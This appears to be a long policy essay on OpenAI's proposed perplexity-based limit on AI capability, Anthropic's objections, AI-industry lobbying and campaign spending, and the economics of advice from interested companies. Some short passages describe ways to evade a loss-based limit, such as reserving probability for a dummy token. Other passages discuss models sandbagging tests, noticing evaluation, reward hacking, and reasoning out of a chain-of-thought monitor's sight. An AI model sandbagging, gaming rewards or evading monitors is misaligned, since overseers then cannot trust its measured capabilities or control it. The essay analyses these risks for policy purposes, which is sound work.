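On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's essay: there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman gave no number or date for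 the first limit, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing its scores, but developers cannot break a limit that has no number.

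Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit defined relative to human ability. Altman and Brockman call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people, while a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't compare a model with people. Someone would have to decide how far above human ability a given score is. Past scores offer little help, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked.

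### What a limit on pre-training would miss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pre-training loss an excellent research tool and welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, and he published Anthropic's curve in return. But he objects to basing a limit on loss, first because reinforcement learning does not affect it. His best examples are OpenAI's own models, whose capability scores come from an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI.

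| Model | OpenAI's pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the same capability scores and reports almost identical losses for GPT-4o and o1. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o more training of a kind that the measure doesn't capture.

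Anthropic calculates the index itself, which may give readers reason to distrust it. It tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which could favour Claude but doesn't affect a comparison between two OpenAI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Google DeepMind, not Anthropic, funded that work. Epoch AI's comparison of o1 and GPT-4o on science questions supports the same conclusion.

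Broader evidence also supports Kaplan. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers also began to use much more computation when models answer. A limit on pre-training would not restrict reinforcement learning or this additional computation.

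The relationship between the two measures is also unstable. METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. Regulators who had used the older relationship to set a limit would have overestimated the newest models' capabilities.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected their scores for tokens, and tested them on text published after they were trained. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 index points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds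 for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the rate of progress.

Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Developers who could not improve their pre-training would probably put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller. Still, half speed might be about the right pace. His result is a better argument for adding a second measure than for abandoning perplexity.

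### Whether the limit would make AI more dangerous

Kaplan also argues that a limit would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. A mistake in how a developer awards points can teach a model to maximize points instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of training environments where such mistakes could occur, and it has linked flawed environments to recent incidents.

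Kaplan's numerical evidence comes from automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Models with stronger pre-training behaved better. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which may explain its low score. Four models from one company are also a small sample, and the comparison does not show what happens when a developer replaces pre-training with more reinforcement learning.

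OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. A model with stronger pre-training can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a chain-of-thought monitor with less to read. Kaplan concedes that both companies have seen signs of this, but he expects the monitors to improve along with the models. The evidence so far does not show which danger is greater.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers have so far had good reason to make their loss as low as they can, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to make it look higher.

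A developer could easily evade a limit based on perplexity. Suppose a model reserves 5% of the probability in every prediction for a dummy token that never appears in any text. Each real token then gets 95% of its former probability, which raises the average log-loss by 0.05. A model with a true score of 0.68 would score 0.73, so it would be permitted under a rule that requires scores to stay above 0.70. Its software would ignore the dummy token in use, so its answers would be as good as before.

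An inspector would catch that trick, but others are harder to spot. A developer could change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model has learned. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan argues that none of these changes has to make the finished model worse, and that customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer could lower its score on a general capability index only by making its product worse or by lying.

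Kaplan's contrast is too simple. As Bengio and colleagues noted, models can underperform when high scores would bring restrictions, so a model could do badly on the test but still work well for customers. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless the developer deliberately worsens the model's score on a known text.

A developer can also obey a limit honestly and still make rapid progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could spend the waiting time improving their training methods, and might then jump far ahead when the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, adds that a thief who stole those methods could suddenly end the slowdown. He would prefer to cap the computation companies use for AI research.

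### Which company each position would favour

OpenAI would benefit from a limit on uncorrected perplexity scores, because Anthropic's shorter tokens would make Anthropic's models seem more advanced. Correcting for token length removes this advantage, and OpenAI's staff readily accepted the correction.

It is harder to say who would benefit from a corrected limit. It would most restrict the developer with the best pre-training, and outsiders cannot tell which one that is. OpenAI has shown that it can improve its models for a while without pre-training gains. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly. But its loss has fallen sharply in 2026, and a limit would stop that. OpenAI is also behind Anthropic on Anthropic's index, and a company in second place has something to gain from any limit that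 the leader reaches first.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to resist such a limit. But Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and Anthropic's best internal model scores 186.3. A limit on that index would probably stop Anthropic first, which makes Kaplan's reply harder to dismiss as self-serving. Anthropic would still have an advantage if it kept calculating the index itself.

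Some of the technical arguments depend more on the companies' word than others. Anyone can check the arithmetic about tokens. The objection about reinforcement learning predates the dispute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) noted that frontier capabilities were improving despite reports that pre-training had slowed, and Ivanov's data also support the objection. The claim that a limit would make AI more dangerous rests mostly on Anthropic's private audits, so it deserves the least weight until someone else repeats them.

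### What a neutral measure would need

A neutral test would use the same text for every developer and keep it hidden until the test. The text would have to be new each time, because developers could train on an old one. It should also be longer than OpenAI's sample, which the company admits is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring partly explains the shape of its curve, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord also objects to testing only on code, because recent models train on more of it. Ivanov found that code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection gave much the same result, so this objection may matter less than it seems, but using a mixed text would take little extra effort.

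The tester would then divide each model's total loss by the number of characters in the text, or by another quantity that does not depend on tokens.

An outside body would have to run the test, and it would need access to the model as it was after pre-training, a version customers never see. Embedded evaluators could run the test on the developer's computers. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer went on to train, and check the developer's training code for tricks like the dummy token.

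Confidentiality would be a problem, though probably a manageable one. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Similarly, a tester could report whether a developer had crossed the limit without revealing its score.

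Since even a perfect test of perplexity would miss reinforcement learning, the same body would need to measure something else too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. The division of computing power may be the easiest to audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their chips. They admit that determined cheating would defeat a basic version of their scheme, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

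Someone would also have to decide when monitoring had improved enough to raise the limit. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If that is right, a strict milestone could keep the limit in place much longer than its supporters expect, while a vague one could allow it to end whenever the developers found it convenient.

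## What companies and investors have asked for since 2023

Until a legislator writes a bill, a company gives up nothing by asking for regulation in general. How companies respond to actual bills is therefore better evidence of what they want. If their positions followed commercial interest alone, they would support rules that mostly burden competitors and oppose rules that mostly burden themselves. Since 2023, most of the large AI companies and their investors have roughly fitted that pattern, though not always.

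### Positions on actual proposals

In 2023 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on how to regulate AI, and the EU was deciding whether its AI Act should cover general-purpose models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 the EU issued a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign to show how they would comply with the AI Act. That same year, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed, and then the federal bills of 2026.

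The table relies on testimony, letters to legislators and submissions to governments where they exist, and otherwise on public statements and press reports. A dash means the organisation took no prominent public position.

| Organisation | Licensing, 2023 | EU AI Act | SB 1047, 2024 | Blocking state laws, 2025 | SB 53 and RAISE | Federal law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked senators for a licensing agency | Lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the code | Against | For | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal commitments; supported RAISE once signed | Mandatory tests, no power to block; override state laws on the same risks |
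| Anthropic | Asked senators for testing and audits | Signed the code | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Against the ten-year ban | Endorsed SB 53; supported RAISE once signed | Mandatory tests, with power to block |
| Google | Preferred existing agencies to a new one | Lobbied to put duties on companies that use the models; signed the code | Against | For | — | Signed the White House accord |
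| Meta | Defended open models | Refused to sign the code | Against | For | Called SB 53 a positive step once signed | Signed the accord |
| xAI | Musk wanted a "referee" | Signed only the code's safety chapter | Musk in favour | — | — | Signed the accord |
| Nvidia | Accepted licensing for some high-risk uses | — | — | For | — | Signed the accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Invested in Mistral, a French developer that lobbied against binding rules | Against | For | Its founders funded a campaign against RAISE's sponsor | Its founders fund groups that want one federal framework |

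OpenAI has the widest gap between its general statements and its lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told senators that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable models and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety rules. But OpenAI had told EU officials, in a document that *Time* published that June, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz never asked for licensing, so they were not being hypocritical when they opposed milder bills.

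### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its requirements were much lighter than a licensing system: developers would have had to take reasonable care, write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that regulating frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, and that Congress had done nothing.

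In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Many people with no financial stake in AI prefer federal rules, but if that preference were OpenAI's main reason for opposing state laws, it should have asked for binding federal rules.

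In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener removed a planned state agency and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. The legislature adopted several of its changes, which weakened the bill. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. The letter fell short of an endorsement, but Anthropic still supported the bill more than any other large developer except xAI, and the law would have covered its own models.

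Google and Meta opposed the bill. Meta objected that it would deter developers from publishing weights, since they would have to answer for what others did with them. That was true, but Meta also had a business interest in the objection because it published the weights of its own models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill in the name of start-ups, although hardly any of them could have spent $100 million on training a model. The firm's stronger interest was probably indirect, because many start-ups build their products on open-weight models that larger companies pay to train.

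Musk wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass SB 1047. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also signed a letter supporting the bill. Many of them presumably held shares or options in companies that were lobbying against it, so their letter is some of the best evidence in the episode that concern about the risks was sincere, though it is not evidence that the bill was well designed.

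### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asked Congress for a federal law with the main duties of existing state laws, including Illinois's yearly audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Federal law would then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

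CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could take away a developer's licence. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if developers submitted five models and CAISI could evaluate only two before the deadline, the other three could be released without a completed CAISI evaluation.

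Khan, who reviewed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that it covers preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. No agreed method exists for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", though its evaluation duties and liability provisions rely on the term. Congress could preempt the state laws with a single sentence, years before CAISI could replace them.

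Khan's criticism of the order of events is stronger than her comparison of the drafting. The preemption clause is only a sentence long, and she herself warns that its scope would invite years of litigation. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but it did not say whether that means when Congress passes the law or when CAISI can do the work. It did say that mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise. A bill could prevent a gap by delaying preemption until that same condition is met.

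Khan also objects to how the tests would be written. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement with the developers, using data they supply. She accepts that this is partly unavoidable, since most of the expertise is inside the companies, but argues that even a neutral law amounts to an industry regime if it relies on benchmarks written by industry. She wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with final authority. The costs for newcomers are also unsettled. OpenAI promised not to lock today's industry structure into law, but a start-up would face audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier, and the blueprint does not define that threshold or specify who would pay.

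In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the three state laws as steps towards a common baseline and groundwork for a national standard (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). This was a large change from March 2025, when OpenAI treated state bills as a burden it needed relief from. In July, it still had not dropped its request for preemption.

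### The interests of the opponents

Investors in small AI companies have a legitimate complaint about fixed costs, but they also have a financial reason to exaggerate it. Andreessen Horowitz calls its cause "Little Tech", but it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so its interests are not only those of small companies. The firm has sometimes been wrong about the science, too. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, it claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. Researchers in the field said at the time that the problem was unsolved, and it still is.

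Chip sellers have a stake in export controls as well as limits on training, because the controls reduce how many customers they have. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators in 2023 that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction". In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. At the time, Nvidia was fighting a proposal in Congress to give American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for its best chips.

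Officials can have financial stakes too. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had kept at least 449 investments with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and Sacks denied having a conflict. By Thompson's definition he had one, because he was advising on policy that could affect the value of his holdings. Representative Nancy Pelosi, whose San Francisco district is home to many AI companies, opposed SB 1047 and said it would do more harm than good. She reported that her husband had bought Nvidia shares in the summer of 2024, while the bill was being debated, but nothing in the record shows that the shares affected her view.

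### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending every quarter. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports second-quarter spending of $1.97 million by Anthropic, $1.25 million by Nvidia and $1.2 million by OpenAI. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

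Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company. The watchdog group POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). POGO evidently counts more kinds of spending than The Next Web does, so its total isn't comparable with the second-quarter figures.

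Lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence, since a chief executive who can call the president may not need many lobbyists. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) reported that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants.

Much more money has gone into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on a race as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Networks* track the two main AI networks through official filings. Each network also includes a nonprofit that may keep its donors secret. Public First's fundraising figure is the nonprofit's own, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The total for Anthropic's two gifts comes from Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight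 over AI regulations in Congress* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or apparent aim | A single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules | Stronger regulation and safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit |
| Raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs | Over $80 million by June 2026, by the nonprofit's own count |
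| Spent on races | $37.6 million by early December 2026 | $20.8 million by July 2026 |

Leading the Future's main super PAC received $50.3 million between August and December 2025, before most of 2026's bills existed, according to accounts published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026). Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists super PACs that Meta runs itself. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta and Google together back another.

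The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, where one candidate was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of the $50.7 million they put into primaries. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost. OpenAI had said it supported RAISE, but its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say that this was not its own position, but that distinction is unlikely to reassure legislators who are considering sponsoring similar laws.

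Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. But if the nonprofit pays for its advocacy with Anthropic's money, it has more left from other donors to spend on candidates. Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself.

The spending may have achieved less than either side hoped. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Sledge suggests that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and the AI committees' biggest general-election bet lost in that state (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency committees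 together had spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates. White is a critic of the technology industry, but election results are easy to check. Those results do not show how the money affected members of Congress who had already decided to avoid the subject and so were never attacked.

### New evidence or a new market position

New evidence of safety does not easily explain why Altman asked for licences in 2023 but called prior approval disastrous in 2025. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. By the time of his 2025 testimony, OpenAI also had much stronger competitors, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, and a new administration disliked regulation. His testimony is consistent with an honest conclusion that falling behind China was the greater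 danger. It is also consistent with a conclusion that licensing was bad for OpenAI, or that nobody in Washington would listen to a request for it.

OpenAI's turn back towards regulation in 2026 has just as many explanations. Models had become much better at hacking, which is a good reason for stricter rules. But California, New York and Illinois had also passed their laws by the summer, so a federal law with the same duties would add little to OpenAI's burden, and preempting state laws would spare it any further ones. Anthropic had also pulled ahead, which made rules that restrain the leader more attractive to OpenAI. OpenAI's support for Illinois's audits went against its narrow interest, since no other state required them. Its later call for limits on capability could hurt its business far more, but it has not yet proposed a specific limit.

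In 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement before harm had occurred, but in 2026 it asked Congress to create a power to block models before release. Amodei attributes the reversal to Claude Mythos Preview and the risks it revealed. Outsiders cannot separate this explanation from a commercial one, because the same model also strengthened Anthropic's position in the market. If a company discovers a new danger by building the best hacking model, strict rules could address the danger and also protect the company's lead.

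Amodei wrote publicly against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI and had no clear lead. The ban would have spared Anthropic every state requirement, and the White House's later hostility suggests that opposing it hurt the company. Anthropic gave up less than it seems, though, because it already published the kind of safety framework that the states wanted to require. Amodei's opposition is fair evidence that Anthropic supported disclosure rules before it had a market lead. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's support for a power to block models, which the company requested only after Mythos.

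Musk's support for SB 1047 seems to go against his interest, since the bill would have covered xAI. The position was consistent with his decade of warnings about AI. But xAI was behind its competitors and could gain from anything that slowed them, and if Musk had opposed the bill, critics would have pointed to xAI's compliance costs. Because self-interest could have explained either choice, it does little to explain the one he made. Musk had also combined warnings about AI with a commercial interest in it in March 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and registered the company that became xAI.

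## What a regulator can learn from an interested adviser

A regulator who cannot tell why a company holds a position can still learn from it by asking whether the company would have said or done the same thing if the facts were different. If a developer would ask for audits however safe its models were, Congress learns nothing about their safety from the request. Economists have found that whether advice from someone with a stake is informative depends mostly on whether anyone can check it and how much the adviser sacrifices by giving it.

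### When talking costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker, wants a somewhat different decision, and can say anything without penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk. They found that the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In the usual example, *t* is how strict a rule the danger justifies, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest anyone proposes). The adviser knows *t*, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants a rule of strictness *t*, and the adviser wants one of strictness *t* + *b*, where *b* is the size of the conflict of interest. Both know *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness of the rule adopted and the strictness it wants.

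Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the regulator believes any number it hears. If *t* is 0.5, the adviser will say 0.6. If the regulator learns to subtract 0.1, the adviser will say 0.7. The adviser can offset any correction this way, so the regulator cannot rely on an exact figure.

It can rely on a rough one. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with "low" meaning that *t* is below a dividing point *x*. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, which is *x*/2 after "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 after "high". The adviser will be honest on both sides of *x* only if it is indifferent between the two responses when *t* is exactly *x*. Its preferred rule, *x* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

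*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3 and the responses are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser that knows *t* is 0.2 wants a rule of 0.3. Saying "low" gets it a rule 0.15 more lenient than it wants, while saying "high" gets it one 0.35 stricter, so it tells the truth. Three ranges would work only if *b* were below 1/12, or about 0.083, so the adviser can report at most two here. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the dividing point falls to 0, so the adviser says "high" whatever it knows and the regulator learns nothing.

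Rough warnings can therefore be informative where precise figures are not. If a company that would gain from strict rules says that its models have become a serious biological risk, officials can reasonably move towards a stricter rule. But if it says that the right revenue threshold is $500 million rather than $300 million, officials learn very little about which is better.

Even rough advice helps the regulator a lot in this example. With no advice, the regulator would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.083. The two messages reduce that expected loss to 0.031. The adviser would also be better off if it could prove what it knows, because its expected loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. A company with a moderate stake therefore has a selfish reason to want inspectors who can verify its claims.

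The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a regulator can do better by letting the adviser write the rule than by listening and then deciding. Here the adviser's rule would always be 0.1 too strict, for a loss of 0.01, which is a third of the loss when the regulator listens and then decides. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting developers write their own safety frameworks, but it requires officials to know that the conflict is small. At *b* = 0.3, the loss from handing over the decision is 0.09, which is worse than ignoring the company altogether. Nobody knows *b* for any AI company, and it surely differs between clauses of the same bill.

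When officials run their own tests, companies may volunteer less information, though this is not an argument against government testing. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) models a decision-maker who has an independent signal of the truth, and finds that this can make an adviser's messages less informative. One plausible reason is that exaggerating is less risky for an adviser who expects the officials' own tests to partly offset its effect on the decision.

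### What to make of silence

In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it, for example because an inspector can check any document they produce.

Suppose each developer has a test result from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), with all five equally likely, and wants the regulator to think its model is safe. If nobody published, the regulator would assume a 3, so developers with a 1 or a 2 would do better by publishing. The average among those still silent is then 4, so developers with a 3 publish as well. That raises the average to 4.5, and developers with a 4 publish. Only developers with a 5 stay silent, so the regulator should read silence as a 5.

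By this reasoning, the bare safety framework that Bullock says xAI published should count against the company, since a developer with good precautions could easily describe them. Microsoft's failure to explain what went wrong with Bing Chat should also count against Microsoft.

The reasoning fails if a developer might have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers that scored a 4 or a 5 can then stay silent and pass as untested, and the regulator's best guess of a silent developer's score drops from 5 to about 3.4. A law that requires developers to run the test and publish the result prevents this.

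Developers can also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Full details of a biology test might help someone make a pathogen, and full details of a training run would help competitors, so safe developers may disclose as little as dangerous ones. A developer could also run twenty tests and publish only the best five results without saying anything false. To detect this, the regulator would need a list of the planned tests before any results came in.

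Most real reporting falls between these two theories, because companies can lie but may be penalized for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, analyzes this case. Advisers almost always exaggerate, and a regulator who understands their incentives can correct for much of the exaggeration. But the regulator cannot do so at the top of the scale, where different advisers all make the same extreme claim. Fines for false reports would therefore help regulators less with the models that developers describe in the strongest terms than with ordinary ones.

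### Paying to be believed

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how employers could learn about a person's ability from a degree even if the person learned nothing useful while earning it. If able people need less effort to earn a degree, some level of education may be worthwhile only for them.

The same condition applies to companies that want regulators to believe they care about safety. An action distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones if a sincere company would lose less by taking it than it would gain by being believed, and an insincere company would lose more than it would gain. Even a large loss is not enough unless it is larger for insincere companies.

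Suppose a delay costs any developer $700 million in sales. A sincere developer values the safety work it can do in the meantime at $400 million, so its net cost is $300 million. If being believed is worth $500 million, only the sincere developer delays. If being believed is worth $1 billion, perhaps because Congress is about to write a law or the company has shares to sell, an insincere developer delays too, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. A delay is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when developers have more to gain from being believed.

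In practice, a developer's delay is usually some evidence of sincerity, but not proof. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a developer is sincere, and that a sincere developer would delay 80% of the time. The delay should raise their estimate to 77% if an insincere developer would delay only 10% of the time, but only to 36% if an insincere one would delay 60% of the time.

### Anthropic's delay and its two-week wait

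On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it needed to.

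The delay sets Anthropic back, but it is hard to measure by how much. Amodei argues that six weeks is very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A complete halt would have used up nearly half of a three-month lead, but work continued. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and related projects, while smaller-scale research went on. Amodei conceded in a footnote that this research would make up some of the delay, but far from all of it. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models remain available, so the company does not lose current sales.

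The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay does little to slow frontier AI development. Lifland's median estimate is that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He and Amodei can both be roughly right, because Anthropic's next product could arrive weeks late while its research, most of which doesn't need the new model, falls only days behind. If so, the delay mainly provides time for security work, which is the purpose Amodei gave for it.

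Anthropic also began a trial in which, after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models' capabilities. Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Lifland still expects it to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. His median estimate is that, if the wait stayed in place throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

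These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes his figures for a longer wait as medians of wide distributions, and there is no reason to think a shorter wait is easier to forecast. Anthropic has also committed only to an experiment, which it could end long before the period he modelled is over. Lifland wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does, so one might expect him to play down small steps. That makes his description of the 14-day wait as non-negligible a little more persuasive.

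Outsiders cannot confirm whether the run would have begun in November, or whether an engineer used the new model on day nine. Embedded evaluators could check planning documents and computer logs, if Anthropic let them publish what they found. METR's October review is a precedent for such access. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

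Both steps also served the company. Better security protects the weights, which are among Anthropic's most valuable assets. A working trial supports the case for the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every developer. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion. ABC News reports, without giving a cause, that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice, though one day's trading can't show that they liked it.

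The delay is probably fair evidence that Anthropic's leaders are worried about security, because a company that wasn't worried would have had little reason to put 100 engineers on those projects. It is weak evidence of how much revenue they would give up. Legislators can't use it to judge whether Anthropic is right about the danger, or whether a particular clause in its draft bill is good.

### OpenAI's pause

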